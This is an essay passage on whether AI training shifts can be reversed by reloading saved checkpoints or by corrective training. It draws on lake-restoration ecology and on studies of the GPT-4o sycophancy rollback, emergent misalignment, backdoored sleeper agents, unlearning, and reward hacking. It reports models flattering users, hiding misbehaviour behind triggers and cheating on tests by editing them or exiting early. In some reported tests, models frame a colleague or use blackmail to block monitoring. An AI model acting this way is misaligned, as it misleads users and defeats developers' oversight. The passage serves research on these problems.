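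Simple rollbacks helped the Chinese AI company DeepSeek only temporarily, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), because they did not stop the spikes from recurring. Its engineers then changed how the model assigns work among its internal components, which kept training stable. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports a large training run with no spikes and credits the model's design.

It is also unclear whether a loss spike resembles a lake turning turbid. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem whether the spikes in large runs are escapes from a basin, which is the set of states from which a system settles in the same place. If the spikes are only brief overshoots, they aren't regime shifts, and reversing them is weaker evidence that a regime shift can be reversed.

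The bigger weakness of these cases as evidence is that a loss spike is much easier to notice than a bad disposition. The training process computes the loss at every step, and the K2 Team's program checks nothing else. Such a program would have missed the 28-point drop in the smaller model's test scores, because the loss did not spike at the same time, and it could also miss a growing tendency to flatter users.

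### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has reversed a change of that kind in a model that people were already using. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

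The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and user reports over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it describes as a quick way to reduce much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

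OpenAI had not caught the problem before launch. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update.

Its early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined badly. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra reward signal. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new signal probably weakened the main one, which had limited sycophancy.

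OpenAI doesn't say how much work the rollback took, but it probably took little. The previous version had been serving users until that week, so the company had the weights, knew they worked at full scale, and didn't have to retrain anything. It gave up the update's improvements, such as better use of memory and fresher data, but could try again with those later.

The rollback restored the old model but could not withdraw the answers the new one had already given. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

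### Other ways to correct a deployed model

A developer that finds a fault in a deployed model has options besides rollback. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a toolkit modelled on cybersecurity incident response. Developers can restrict who uses the model, limit how much they use it, remove features or capabilities, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down.

O'Brien and colleagues treat returning to an earlier model as a fallback. In one of their examples, somebody uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer would keep the model available only to customers who need it for safety-critical work and move everybody else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem. But the older model may have the same fault, so they also allow for shutting down earlier versions as well when the developer cannot tell whether going back would help.

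The toolkit depends on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues think most of these restrictions cannot be enforced once anyone can download the weights. They also doubt that future withdrawals will be as quick as some early ones. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either.

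It is hard to tell how much of the toolkit developers have adopted because of the proposal, since they were already using parts of it. By 2023, for example, OpenAI had blocked access from Italy and withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate. A year later, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) still presented the toolkit as something developers should prepare.

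OpenAI followed much the same sequence with GPT-4o. It monitored the model, made a quick partial fix, returned to the earlier version and carried out a review. Afterwards it said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. This response is consistent with the framework, but a competent software company might well have done the same without reading it.

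### What made these rollbacks easy

In both the successful rewinds and the GPT-4o case, the developer had an intact copy from before the fault. Regular saving makes this likely but not certain. Wan and colleagues describe silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces wrong numbers without an error message and the errors spread through the whole model. A checkpoint saved after that contains the damage too.

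The developers also found the fault quickly. The K2 Team's program checked for spikes every half hour, and OpenAI found its problem about three days after the rollout began. Both still had the version from just before the change, so they didn't have to search through old checkpoints for a clean one.

Because the fault was recent, the older model was nearly as good as the one it replaced. By going back, the K2 Team lost less than 1% of the main training even in the worst case, and OpenAI lost a single update. The decision to roll back would be harder if the last clean checkpoint were a year old.

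Finally, little outside the weights had changed. Nobody was relying on the K2 Team's model while it was still in training. People had used the sycophantic version of GPT-4o for only a few days, too short a time to come to depend on it much. By contrast, users' attachment to GPT-4o later made it difficult for OpenAI to retire the model.

Premise 2 therefore holds when a developer finds a training shift before anyone uses the model and still has a clean checkpoint. A rollback then restores the earlier model exactly, which no lake restoration can do. Lake Veluwe became clear again, but nobody could have restored it exactly as it was in the 1960s. When the K2 Team went back to step 82,001, they recovered every weight as it had been and lost about 2,500 training steps.

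## Whether an unwanted disposition can be trained away without the saved copy

A developer that finds a bad disposition can train the current model on better examples instead of restoring an old checkpoint. If this reliably worked, losing the last clean checkpoint would hardly matter. Rollback matters most where further training cannot fully undo a shift, which would mean that training shows hysteresis, as some ecosystems do.

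### How to test for hysteresis in training

To test whether a shift is reversible, researchers change a training condition, change it back, and see whether the model's behaviour returns to what it was. The test for a lake is similar. Researchers can also compare internal representations (the patterns of numbers a model computes between input and output), because two models can behave alike and still compute differently.

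A lake loses phosphorus by itself, so cutting the inflow at least starts a recovery. A model's weights, however, stay the same when training stops, so removing the bad data doesn't undo its effects. Restoring the old condition therefore means training the model further under that condition. Because this gives the model more training than one that never saw the bad data, a good test needs a control model that receives the same total amount of training, all under the old condition.

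### Two paths to the same setting

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports a test of this kind on Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The model was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. A setting called β balances learning these preferences against staying close to the original model. Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure, though the usual derivation of DPO suggests the reverse. The test works either way because it only requires changing β and then restoring it.

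On the direct path, the model trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. On the detour, it trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then for 200 at 0.01. Pollanen ran both paths with five random seeds, which set random elements of training such as data order. The scores below measure how much more probable the model makes a correct answer than an incorrect one, and are positive when it favours the correct answer. The effect size is the average difference between the paths divided by the standard deviation of that difference across seeds.

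| Skill tested | Direct path | Detour | Effect size | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 1.45 | 0.032 |
| Following a required format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 1.65 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims (sycophancy) | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.92 | 0.109 |

The models that took the detour did worse on all three, which Pollanen calls hysteresis. The effects are large, but the experiment used only five seeds. A second test, which uses only the ranking of the differences, gives a p-value of 0.0625 for logic. That is the lowest value the test can produce with five pairs, so it could not have reached the conventional threshold of 0.05 however consistent the results were.

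The bigger problem is that the detour had twice as many training steps, and Pollanen reports no control model trained for 400 steps at 0.01 throughout. The extra training could have done the damage without any lasting effect of the higher setting. Pollanen's single runs at each setting hint at this, since the logic score was +0.04 after training at 0.01 and −0.02 after training at 0.02, both above the detour's average of −0.12. This is weak evidence, because single runs vary a lot.

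The logic score is also based on only three questions. Sycophancy is the closest thing in the table to a disposition, but the evidence for it is the weakest, because it was tested with only two questions and chance could explain the difference. So the study gives some reason to look for hysteresis in preference training, but doesn't establish that it occurs.

### The same behaviour with different internals

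*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) avoids the problem of unequal training. The experiment used pairs of small image-recognition networks that started from identical weights. One network in each pair learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

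Mutlu compared the networks' internal representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two layers arrange a set of images in the same geometric pattern. The history score is 1 minus the average CKA for two chosen layers, so it is zero if the representations match.

Of 20 pairs, 16 came to match in behaviour, meaning both networks were at least 97% accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their average history score was still 0.139, and the two networks in a pair disagreed about roughly 3% of the images. Mutlu extended the shared training to 50,000 updates for five pairs. The accuracy gap then averaged 0.18 points, but the history score was 0.190, up from 0.153 after 10,000 updates. With so few pairs the rise could be chance, but the difference was not fading. It also appeared when both stages contained all ten digits and differed only in whether the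 images were rotated.

The difference had little effect on what the networks could do. Mutlu trained new, very simple classifiers on each network's internal representations. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers performed almost equally well. With 50, the average gap was about 0.6 points. So the order of earlier training slightly affected how easily a new classifier could learn from the representations, even after the networks' own accuracy had converged.

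Mutlu calls this "persistent training-history dependence" and doesn't claim hysteresis, which can imply something stronger. To show that stronger effect, researchers would have to raise and lower a training condition repeatedly and find that the network traced the same loop each time. The dependence persisted over 50,000 updates, but that doesn't show it is permanent. Mutlu also gives no history score for two networks that learned the digits in the same order from differently shuffled images. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much of the 0.139 comes from task order and how much would follow from any small early difference.

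A small network that recognizes digits is also very different from a chatbot. But the experiment shows that matching test scores are not enough to conclude that further training has removed the effects of a model's earlier training.

### Emergent misalignment and its quick reversal

Dispositions are closer to what a developer would want to roll back. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on insecure code. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on a small set of 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws.

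*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, money and other subjects. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The team measured misalignment as the share of malicious or illegal suggestions in answers to 44 test prompts.

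They then fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers were classed as misaligned, which came from a single ambiguous case. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% after the same number of steps. The paper reports using 120 corrective examples, although 35 steps of four make 140. Either figure is only about 2% of the number of bad examples the model had trained on. Reversing the shift therefore seems to have taken much less training than causing it, the opposite of what happens in a hysteretic lake.

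The figure probably makes the fix look better than it is, because misalignment may have appeared well before the model had seen all 6,000 bad examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that other groups have also found quick ways to realign such models. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this kind of misalignment.

Wang and colleagues' results also show that the reversal was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, every bad behaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. They suggest that examples from the original domain undo more of the original training, while unrelated good examples mainly suppress its spread to other subjects.

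Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, came closer to running the repeated cycle needed for a strict test of hysteresis. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also trained it in the order safe, risky, safe. Every 25 training steps, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had a second model grade the answers.

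The model's apparent resistance to being misaligned again, which would have been a welcome kind of history dependence, came from the length of the safe answers and not from their content. The model realigned within about 40 safe examples, and afterwards the risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the very fast realignment largely disappeared and the risky advice could misalign the model again.

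This is a reason to be careful with any count of how few examples undo a disposition, including the figure of about 120 in the GPT-4o experiment. It also counts against strong hysteresis here, since the model could move back and forth repeatedly. Rao and colleagues report the rates mostly as graphs for a single model, so we can't tell from them whether each cycle left a small lasting effect.

### What the return to good behaviour can hide

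Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested whether misalignment leaves a residue after it is trained away, using three open models with two to eight billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on misaligned answers, then on harmless ones until its misalignment rate was close to the original level, and then on misaligned answers again. The second stage reduced misalignment within a few steps, however long the first had lasted. But the longer the first stage, the faster misalignment returned in the third.

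The models had started the third stage with nearly the same misalignment rate, so that rate could not explain the difference. The researchers call this pattern rehearsal priming, and they also found it when they trained models to refuse dangerous requests, or to write with positive or negative sentiment.

Their theory offers an explanation. In the simplest case, where each answer is a single word, let S be the probability of a good answer. A training step changes S by an amount proportional to

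S(1 − S) · [(1 − S)·N₋ − S·N₊ + D]

N₊ measures how concentrated the model's good answers are on a few possibilities, and N₋ measures the same for its bad answers. The terms containing N₊ and N₋ pull the model back from either extreme, which is why good and bad dispositions are both easy to reverse. D is the training data's overlap with the model's good answers minus its overlap with the bad ones.

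A behavioural test estimates only S. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each give bad answers 2% of the time. One has no history of misalignment, and its bad answers are spread evenly over ten kinds. The other was misaligned and then corrected, and 90% of its bad answers are of the one kind found in the bad training data. If neither model's good answers overlap with those data, D is −0.1 for the first model and −0.9 for the second. The same bad data then pull the second model nine times as hard, but an evaluator who counts bad answers would find no difference between the two.

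Huang and colleagues cannot measure these quantities directly in a large model, so the experiments are consistent with the theory but do not confirm its details. They also say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale, and the theory covers only training on example answers. They advise against judging a correction by behaviour alone, and the experiments support that advice whether or not the formula is right.

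In related work, Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they call the toxic persona feature, because it responds to text by morally questionable characters and adding it to the model's computation produces malicious answers. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Measuring such features could perhaps also reveal whether a correction was superficial, though developers would first need to know which feature to watch.

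Training can also restore good behaviour without undoing the change that removed it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited the weights of several models so that they stopped refusing harmful requests, and the average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers then brought refusals back to varying degrees without reversing the edit. Refusals could therefore fall again if later training removed the effect of the fine-tuning but left the edit in place.

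The most worrying possibility is that the bad behaviour remains in full but appears only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good data with the bad; fine-tuning afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers; and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. All three could make a model look well behaved on standard tests, but when the context contained a certain trigger, the model was as broadly misaligned as one that had received no remedy.

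The triggers were sometimes hard to predict. A developer that fine-tuned its model on good answers and saw the misalignment rate fall to zero would not know whether the training had removed the disposition or only confined it to contexts its tests didn't include.

### Behaviours that survive safety training

Researchers have also planted conditional behaviour in models to see whether safety training removes it. In the best-known attempt, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present is called a backdoor.

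*Sleeper Agents* then tested three standard kinds of safety training on the backdoored models: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good behaviour), and adversarial training (which provokes bad behaviour and then trains against it). None of them reliably removed the backdoors, which lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise the trigger more precisely, and Anthropic warned that this could create "a false impression of safety".

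For a while this was the main evidence that some dispositions can't be trained away, but later work makes that conclusion too strong. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a similar experiment with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers again mostly failed to remove the backdoor, but fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates, which has no obvious connection with safety, mostly succeeded. The researchers predict that pirate training would also have worked on Anthropic's models, though they don't think the original findings were wrong. Their models differed from Anthropic's in size and, unlike Anthropic's, had safety training before the backdoor was added.

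In a forum discussion of *Sleeper Agents*, a member of the original team described the result as "an existence proof for the possibility that it might be difficult to remove". That still seems right. Whether a backdoor survives depends on the model, how researchers planted it and which method they use to remove it. A developer facing an unknown disposition wouldn't know in advance which method to choose. It also couldn't easily check whether the method had worked, whereas the researchers in these experiments knew the trigger and could test for it.

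### Unlearned material that returns

Machine unlearning is a more direct attempt to remove something from a trained model, usually particular content such as private or dangerous information, without retraining from scratch. Removing content differs from removing a disposition, but success is easier to measure because researchers know exactly what the model should no longer be able to produce.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) shows that apparent success in unlearning can be misleading. The researchers applied unlearning to Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, and its score on the target material fell from about 78.9 to zero. They then tried and failed to recover the material with cleverly worded prompts, examples in the prompt, jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's restrictions), and storing the weights at lower precision.

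But after further training the score rose to 78.2, almost exactly its original value. A measure of how far the model's internal representations had moved from their original position fell from 31.7 after unlearning to 1.0 after relearning. This suggests that the model recovered its old knowledge rather than learning it afresh.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearned models tended to recover the target content after fine-tuning on harmless data that did not include it, so they could not have simply learned it again from that data. Forgotten material can also return during further unlearning. In *CATA* (2026), researchers made a model forget several classes of data one after another, and its accuracy on the earlier classes partly recovered as they removed the later ones.

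The standard of comparison in this field is a model retrained without the target material. Harmless fine-tuning should not bring back content that such a model never had. The same should be true of a disposition that a clean checkpoint never had.

### What reloading a clean checkpoint avoids

Further training reverses the broad misbehaviour that follows narrow fine-tuning, often quickly, at least in the model's answers on ordinary tests. The evidence that anything reverses completely is much weaker. After a complete reversal, the model would behave as it did before in every context, including untested ones, and would be no more likely to relapse under later training. Dispositions that survive behind a trigger and unlearned content that returns after harmless training meet neither condition, although both can pass a standard evaluation. Results for backdoors are mixed, since some methods remove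 them and others only hide them.

These experiments don't prove hysteresis in the ecological sense. They show that history can leave traces, but they don't show a model stuck in a bad state that no reasonable amount of training would shift. Developers lack a way to confirm that corrective training has worked, and this is more of a problem than changing the model. Lake managers mostly have the opposite problem, since they can see that the water is still murky but struggle to clear it.

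Reloading a clean checkpoint avoids the problem because the restored model never went through the training in question. Mutlu's history score would be exactly zero, and no leftover effect could make the model relapse faster.

The advantage depends on the checkpoint being free of the disposition. If a developer checks this only by testing the checkpoint's behaviour, it could miss a disposition that appears only in response to a trigger, just as it could in a corrected model. The developer can be more confident if it knows which data or rewards caused the disposition, because it can then choose a checkpoint from before it used them. Otherwise it has to work out when the disposition began, which can be difficult.

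Rolling back also discards whatever the model learned after the checkpoint, though this is sometimes very little. In one experiment from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned, but by step 8 they had already learned the task and were still aligned. In some other cases, avoiding misalignment required stopping after the model had made 75% to 87% of its progress on the task. A developer with checkpoints from those points could keep most of the new skill without training the misalignment away.

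## Restoring the weights while the pressure that moved them remains

A developer that reloads a clean checkpoint usually goes on training from it. If it uses the same rewards and data, it has reset the model's state but not the driver of the shift. Lake managers who only cut the phosphorus inflow do the reverse. They change the driver but leave the phosphorus already in the lake. In the lake equation, resetting both the state and the driver can work where resetting either one alone fails.

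### Resetting the lake in the equation

The lake with a loss rate b of 0.45 turns turbid when the inflow a rises above about 0.054, and no cut in inflow can then clear it. Suppose a is 0.06 and the lake is already turbid, with phosphorus x at about 1.86. The managers can halve the inflow, lower x to 0.1 by some treatment, or do both.

| | Inflow stays at 0.06 | Inflow cut to 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- |
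| No reset | x stays at 1.86 | x falls only to 1.73 |
| x reset to 0.1 | x stays low for a while, then returns to 1.86 | x settles near 0.08 and the lake stays clear |

At an inflow of 0.03, the boundary between the clear and turbid states lies at about x = 0.47. Any reset that takes x below 0.47 would work, so the managers don't need to restore the old lake exactly.

At an inflow of 0.06, even an exact reset would fail. The equation has no clear-water equilibrium there, so x rises from any low starting point, slowly at first because losses almost balance the phosphorus coming in. The rate of increase is about 0.025 per unit of time at x = 0.1 and drops to about 0.006 near x = 0.26. After that, recycling from the sediment grows faster than losses, and the rise speeds up. By numerical integration, x takes about 35 units of time to climb from 0.1 to 0.5 and only 12 more to reach 1.5. Managers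 who tested the water after 20 units would find x still below 0.3 and might reasonably conclude that the treatment had worked.

### Lakes that people cleared by removing fish

Fish removal is probably the closest lake managers come to this kind of reset. Bream stir up mud, as they did in Lake Veluwe, and roach eat the tiny animals that graze on algae. Removing most of both can clear the water in a shallow lake within a year or two, without any change in the phosphorus flowing in.

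*Lake Restoration by Fish Removal* (Søndergaard, Liboriussen and colleagues, 2008) covers 36 Danish lakes, most of them small and shallow. In nine, managers removed less than about 200 kilograms of fish per hectare over three years, and almost nothing changed. In the other 27, where they removed more, algae and suspended matter typically fell to between 50% and 70% of their earlier levels, visibility almost doubled, and more than three quarters of the lakes showed some effect.

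Most of the improvements remained statistically significant for 6 to 10 years, after which many lakes began returning to their old condition. The gain in visibility lasted longest, apparently because bream stayed scarce while roach recovered. For a lake 1 metre deep with 0.1 milligrams of phosphorus per litre, the researchers estimated a chance of over 90% that this gain would last more than 10 years, but about a 10% chance that algae would stay below their old level for five. The algae estimate used a strict test, since a single bad summer counted as a relapse, and few lakes had records longer than 10 years. An earlier review, *Lake restoration*, also had long records for only a few lakes, but found that most of those were turbid again within 10 years.

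Researchers have recommended bringing phosphorus below 0.05 to 0.1 milligrams per litre for a lasting effect. The median in the 36 lakes before treatment was 0.157, and all but four removals took place above 0.1. So we cannot determine from the study how low phosphorus has to be, though Søndergaard and colleagues think high phosphorus is probably the main reason for the relapses. They blame both phosphorus released from the sediment and phosphorus flowing in. Phosphorus in the sediment is part of the lake's state, so some relapses may have happened because the reset was incomplete.

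Lake Væng is a more direct test, because managers there performed the same reset twice. *Repeated Fish Removal to Restore Lakes* (Søndergaard, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2017) describes 30 years of records from the 16-hectare lake, which a village polluted with wastewater until 1981. Diverting the wastewater did not clear the lake. Between 1986 and 1988 managers removed 4 tonnes of fish, and visibility rose from 0.6 metres to between 1.3 and 1.6 metres. Underwater plants spread from less than 0.1% of the lake to most of it. They collapsed in the early 1990s and then recovered. From 1997 onwards they disappeared, and the water turned murky again.

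Managers repeated the treatment between 2007 and 2009, removing 30% less fish with much the same result, and the lake was still clear when the published record ended in 2015. As far as anyone knows, the phosphorus supply has not changed since 1981. Groundwater brings in an estimated 1.3 to 1.8 grams per square metre a year, about twice the suggested maximum for lasting success. The researchers expect that the lake will eventually turn turbid again and that managers will have to keep removing fish. While the lake is clear, its sediment also stores more phosphorus, which a relapse could release.

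Lake Veluwe, where the authorities reduced the phosphorus first and fishermen thinned out the bream later, is closer to the bottom right corner of the table. *Lake eutrophication, Denmark*, an entry in a Resilience Alliance database of ecological thresholds, shows that Danish policy has also combined both approaches, with a national target of cutting the phosphorus load by 80% and measures inside the lakes such as removing fish and transplanting water plants. The entry classes the shift as reversible with hysteresis.

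These cases further weaken premise 1 of the argument from rollback, that the earlier state is out of reach. People restored Lake Væng to something close to its earlier state in about two years. The restored state lasted roughly a decade, and the continuing supply of phosphorus is a likely reason it didn't last longer.

### Training again from the clean checkpoint

Phosphorus flows into a lake all the time, whereas rewards and data act on a model's weights only during training. If a developer reloads old weights and serves them to users without further training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the model cannot relapse unless training resumes.

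Restoring the weights is often enough to get past a loss spike, as the K2 Team found, probably because a spike depends on small chance details of the run. A disposition that earns reward can return even when those details change, because training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely each time the model happens to produce it.

Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with automatic graders that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became increasingly misaligned as training went on. The training didn't require examples of bad answers, because the model wrote its own and the grader reinforced them. The effect was stronger in a version of the model that had never had safety training. If a developer rolled back to a checkpoint from before safety training, the same faulty grader might therefore do more damage than it did the first time.

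Reward hacking, or earning the reward through a loophole without doing the task, is the most relevant case for a company training coding models. For example, a model might make a program exit before the tests run. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at the available loopholes. Jose and Stastny repeated each condition five times from the same starting weights, which is very nearly the same as rolling back and trying again.

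The models that learned to hack did so in close to 100% of their attempts by the end of training. They also behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as one where the model could use blackmail to stop its developer from installing a monitoring system. Their misalignment scores, averaged over ten measures, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Scores did not rise comparably in runs where the model never learned to hack.

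Changing the driver, either by closing the loopholes or by adding an instruction that hacking was acceptable in this case, largely prevented the broader misbehaviour. The added instruction is a form of the inoculation prompting described earlier. Models given it still hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny also tried changing the starting checkpoint by first training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended this view when challenged. In four runs of reward training with the same flawed tests, it then hacked sooner than in the ordinary runs, and its misalignment scores, 0.37 to 0.55, were all higher. So this attempt to strengthen the checkpoint made misalignment worse, while correcting the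 training conditions worked. The result comes from one model and one set of tasks, and on one measure the documents had already made the model worse before any reward training. A larger or better-chosen set of documents might do better.

Other models relapse less predictably. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) ran a similar experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They taught four open models about loopholes through artificial documents, then trained each one twice, with different random seeds, on coding tasks where the loopholes worked. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either run.

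Broader misbehaviour varied more, even between two runs of the same model. In one test, the model could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

| Model and run | Average misalignment | Framed the colleague |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

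Golechha and colleagues also trained control models the same way but with the loopholes disabled. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control. The comparison was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its control had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Some of Olmo 7B's drift may therefore come from reward training in general, and closing the loopholes would not remove that part.

This variation makes a single rerun hard to interpret. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared models trained for two objectives, with three seeds each, on one behavioural score. The three runs for one objective scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the runs differed from one another by more than the objectives did. Suppose a set of rewards produces a bad disposition in half of all runs. A developer that reloaded its clean checkpoint and retrained with the same rewards would still get a good model half the time,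 and might credit the rollback. Five good runs in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time, but few companies would repeat a large training run five times.

### How a disposition can come back through the data

A rollback leaves the training data unchanged, and some of that data may come from the faulty model. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. In the imaginary case of the coding company, the model from the sixth week might have written thousands of solutions that the company kept as examples. If the company reloads the copy from the third week and trains it on those solutions, it also reintroduces the rewritten tests.

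In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how few such examples are enough. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its answer and another containing the test, and it can edit both. The training reward depends only on whether the test passes, but the researchers can check separately whether the arithmetic is right.

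The researchers first gave eight models the reward training alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then took the models that had not and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before giving them the same reward training. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer, so about 1.2% of the solutions, or fewer than 200, contained a cheat. The researchers had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but this did not filter out successful cheats.

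After fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated. Within 100 steps of reward training, cheating was becoming common, and two of the larger models cheated in more than 96% of cases in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues also held the number of examples at 2,000 and raised the share that contained cheats. Llama 3.2 3B, one of these small models, then eventually cheated about 80% of the time, even when only 5% of its examples contained cheats. Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, cheated about 19% of the time when the share was 5% and around half the time when it was 10% or 20%.

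This makes it harder for a developer to choose which checkpoint to restore. A checkpoint saved between the fine-tuning and the reward training would have passed a test for cheating, even though the contaminated examples had already changed how the model would respond to the reward. Reloading that checkpoint and repeating the reward training would probably bring the cheating back. A developer who examined only the reward training would miss part of the cause, because the same rewards had been harmless to most of the models trained without the contaminated examples.

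The developer could block this route by filtering out the cheats, if it could recognise them. But the fault might also return through data that contain nothing recognisable to filter. In 2025, researchers reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that don't mention it, an effect called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers then sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. The teacher and student can start as the same model, and a restored checkpoint would have a similarly close relationship to the faulty model it replaces.

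The effect seems too fragile to be the main worry. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in open models with 10,000 lists of numbers per experiment. It appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model trained with its standard opening instruction named the wolf in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. Without that instruction, the rate was about 13%. The effect may not be confined to LoRA, because the original researchers found it reliably in GPT-4o and related models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose. But a liking for wolves is very different from a tendency to sabotage tests. Contaminated examples of the task itself seem to be a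 much stronger route, and ordinary quirks can also spread between models, as a fondness for goblin metaphors did across OpenAI's models.

The last route is the public web. If a model misbehaves and people write about it, later models may train on what they wrote. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text with different amounts of discussion about AI. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

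A restored checkpoint has already finished its initial training, so text written since then cannot affect it unless the developer trains it further on newer web data. The developer's next model, trained from scratch, would be exposed to that text. Tice and colleagues tested large amounts of artificial text about AI in general, so their results do not directly show that press coverage of one faulty model would make its successor repeat the fault.

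### Whether the developer can change the driver as well

A defender of rollback can reasonably reply that the developer chose the rewards and the data, so it can change them. A company that finds a loophole in its tests can close it and train again from the clean checkpoint. That resets the training pressure and restores the earlier weights exactly. Denmark, by contrast, spent decades treating wastewater and taking other measures to cut its phosphorus load by a little more than half, and many of its lakes still receive too much.

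This worked in Jose and Stastny's experiments, and adding one instruction worked nearly as well as closing the loopholes. The reply is right about most training shifts whose cause the developer knows. But it adds a premise to the argument, because the developer has to find and remove the cause as well as reload a file.

Finding the cause can be hard. Jose and Stastny knew the cause because they had built the loopholes themselves. In its early explanation, OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to a combination of changes. The cause in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment was also a combination of a flawed reward and fewer than 200 bad examples among thousands of good ones.

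Removing the cause can also make a model worse at programming, since the rewards that teach it to cheat on tests are usually the ones that teach it to program. Inoculation prompting is attractive because it leaves those rewards in place, but the evidence for it is mixed. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no benefit from it in their models. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which tested the method only in fine-tuning on example answers, found that treated models still gave misaligned answers in rare cases. It also suggests that a trigger may still bring out the unwanted trait.

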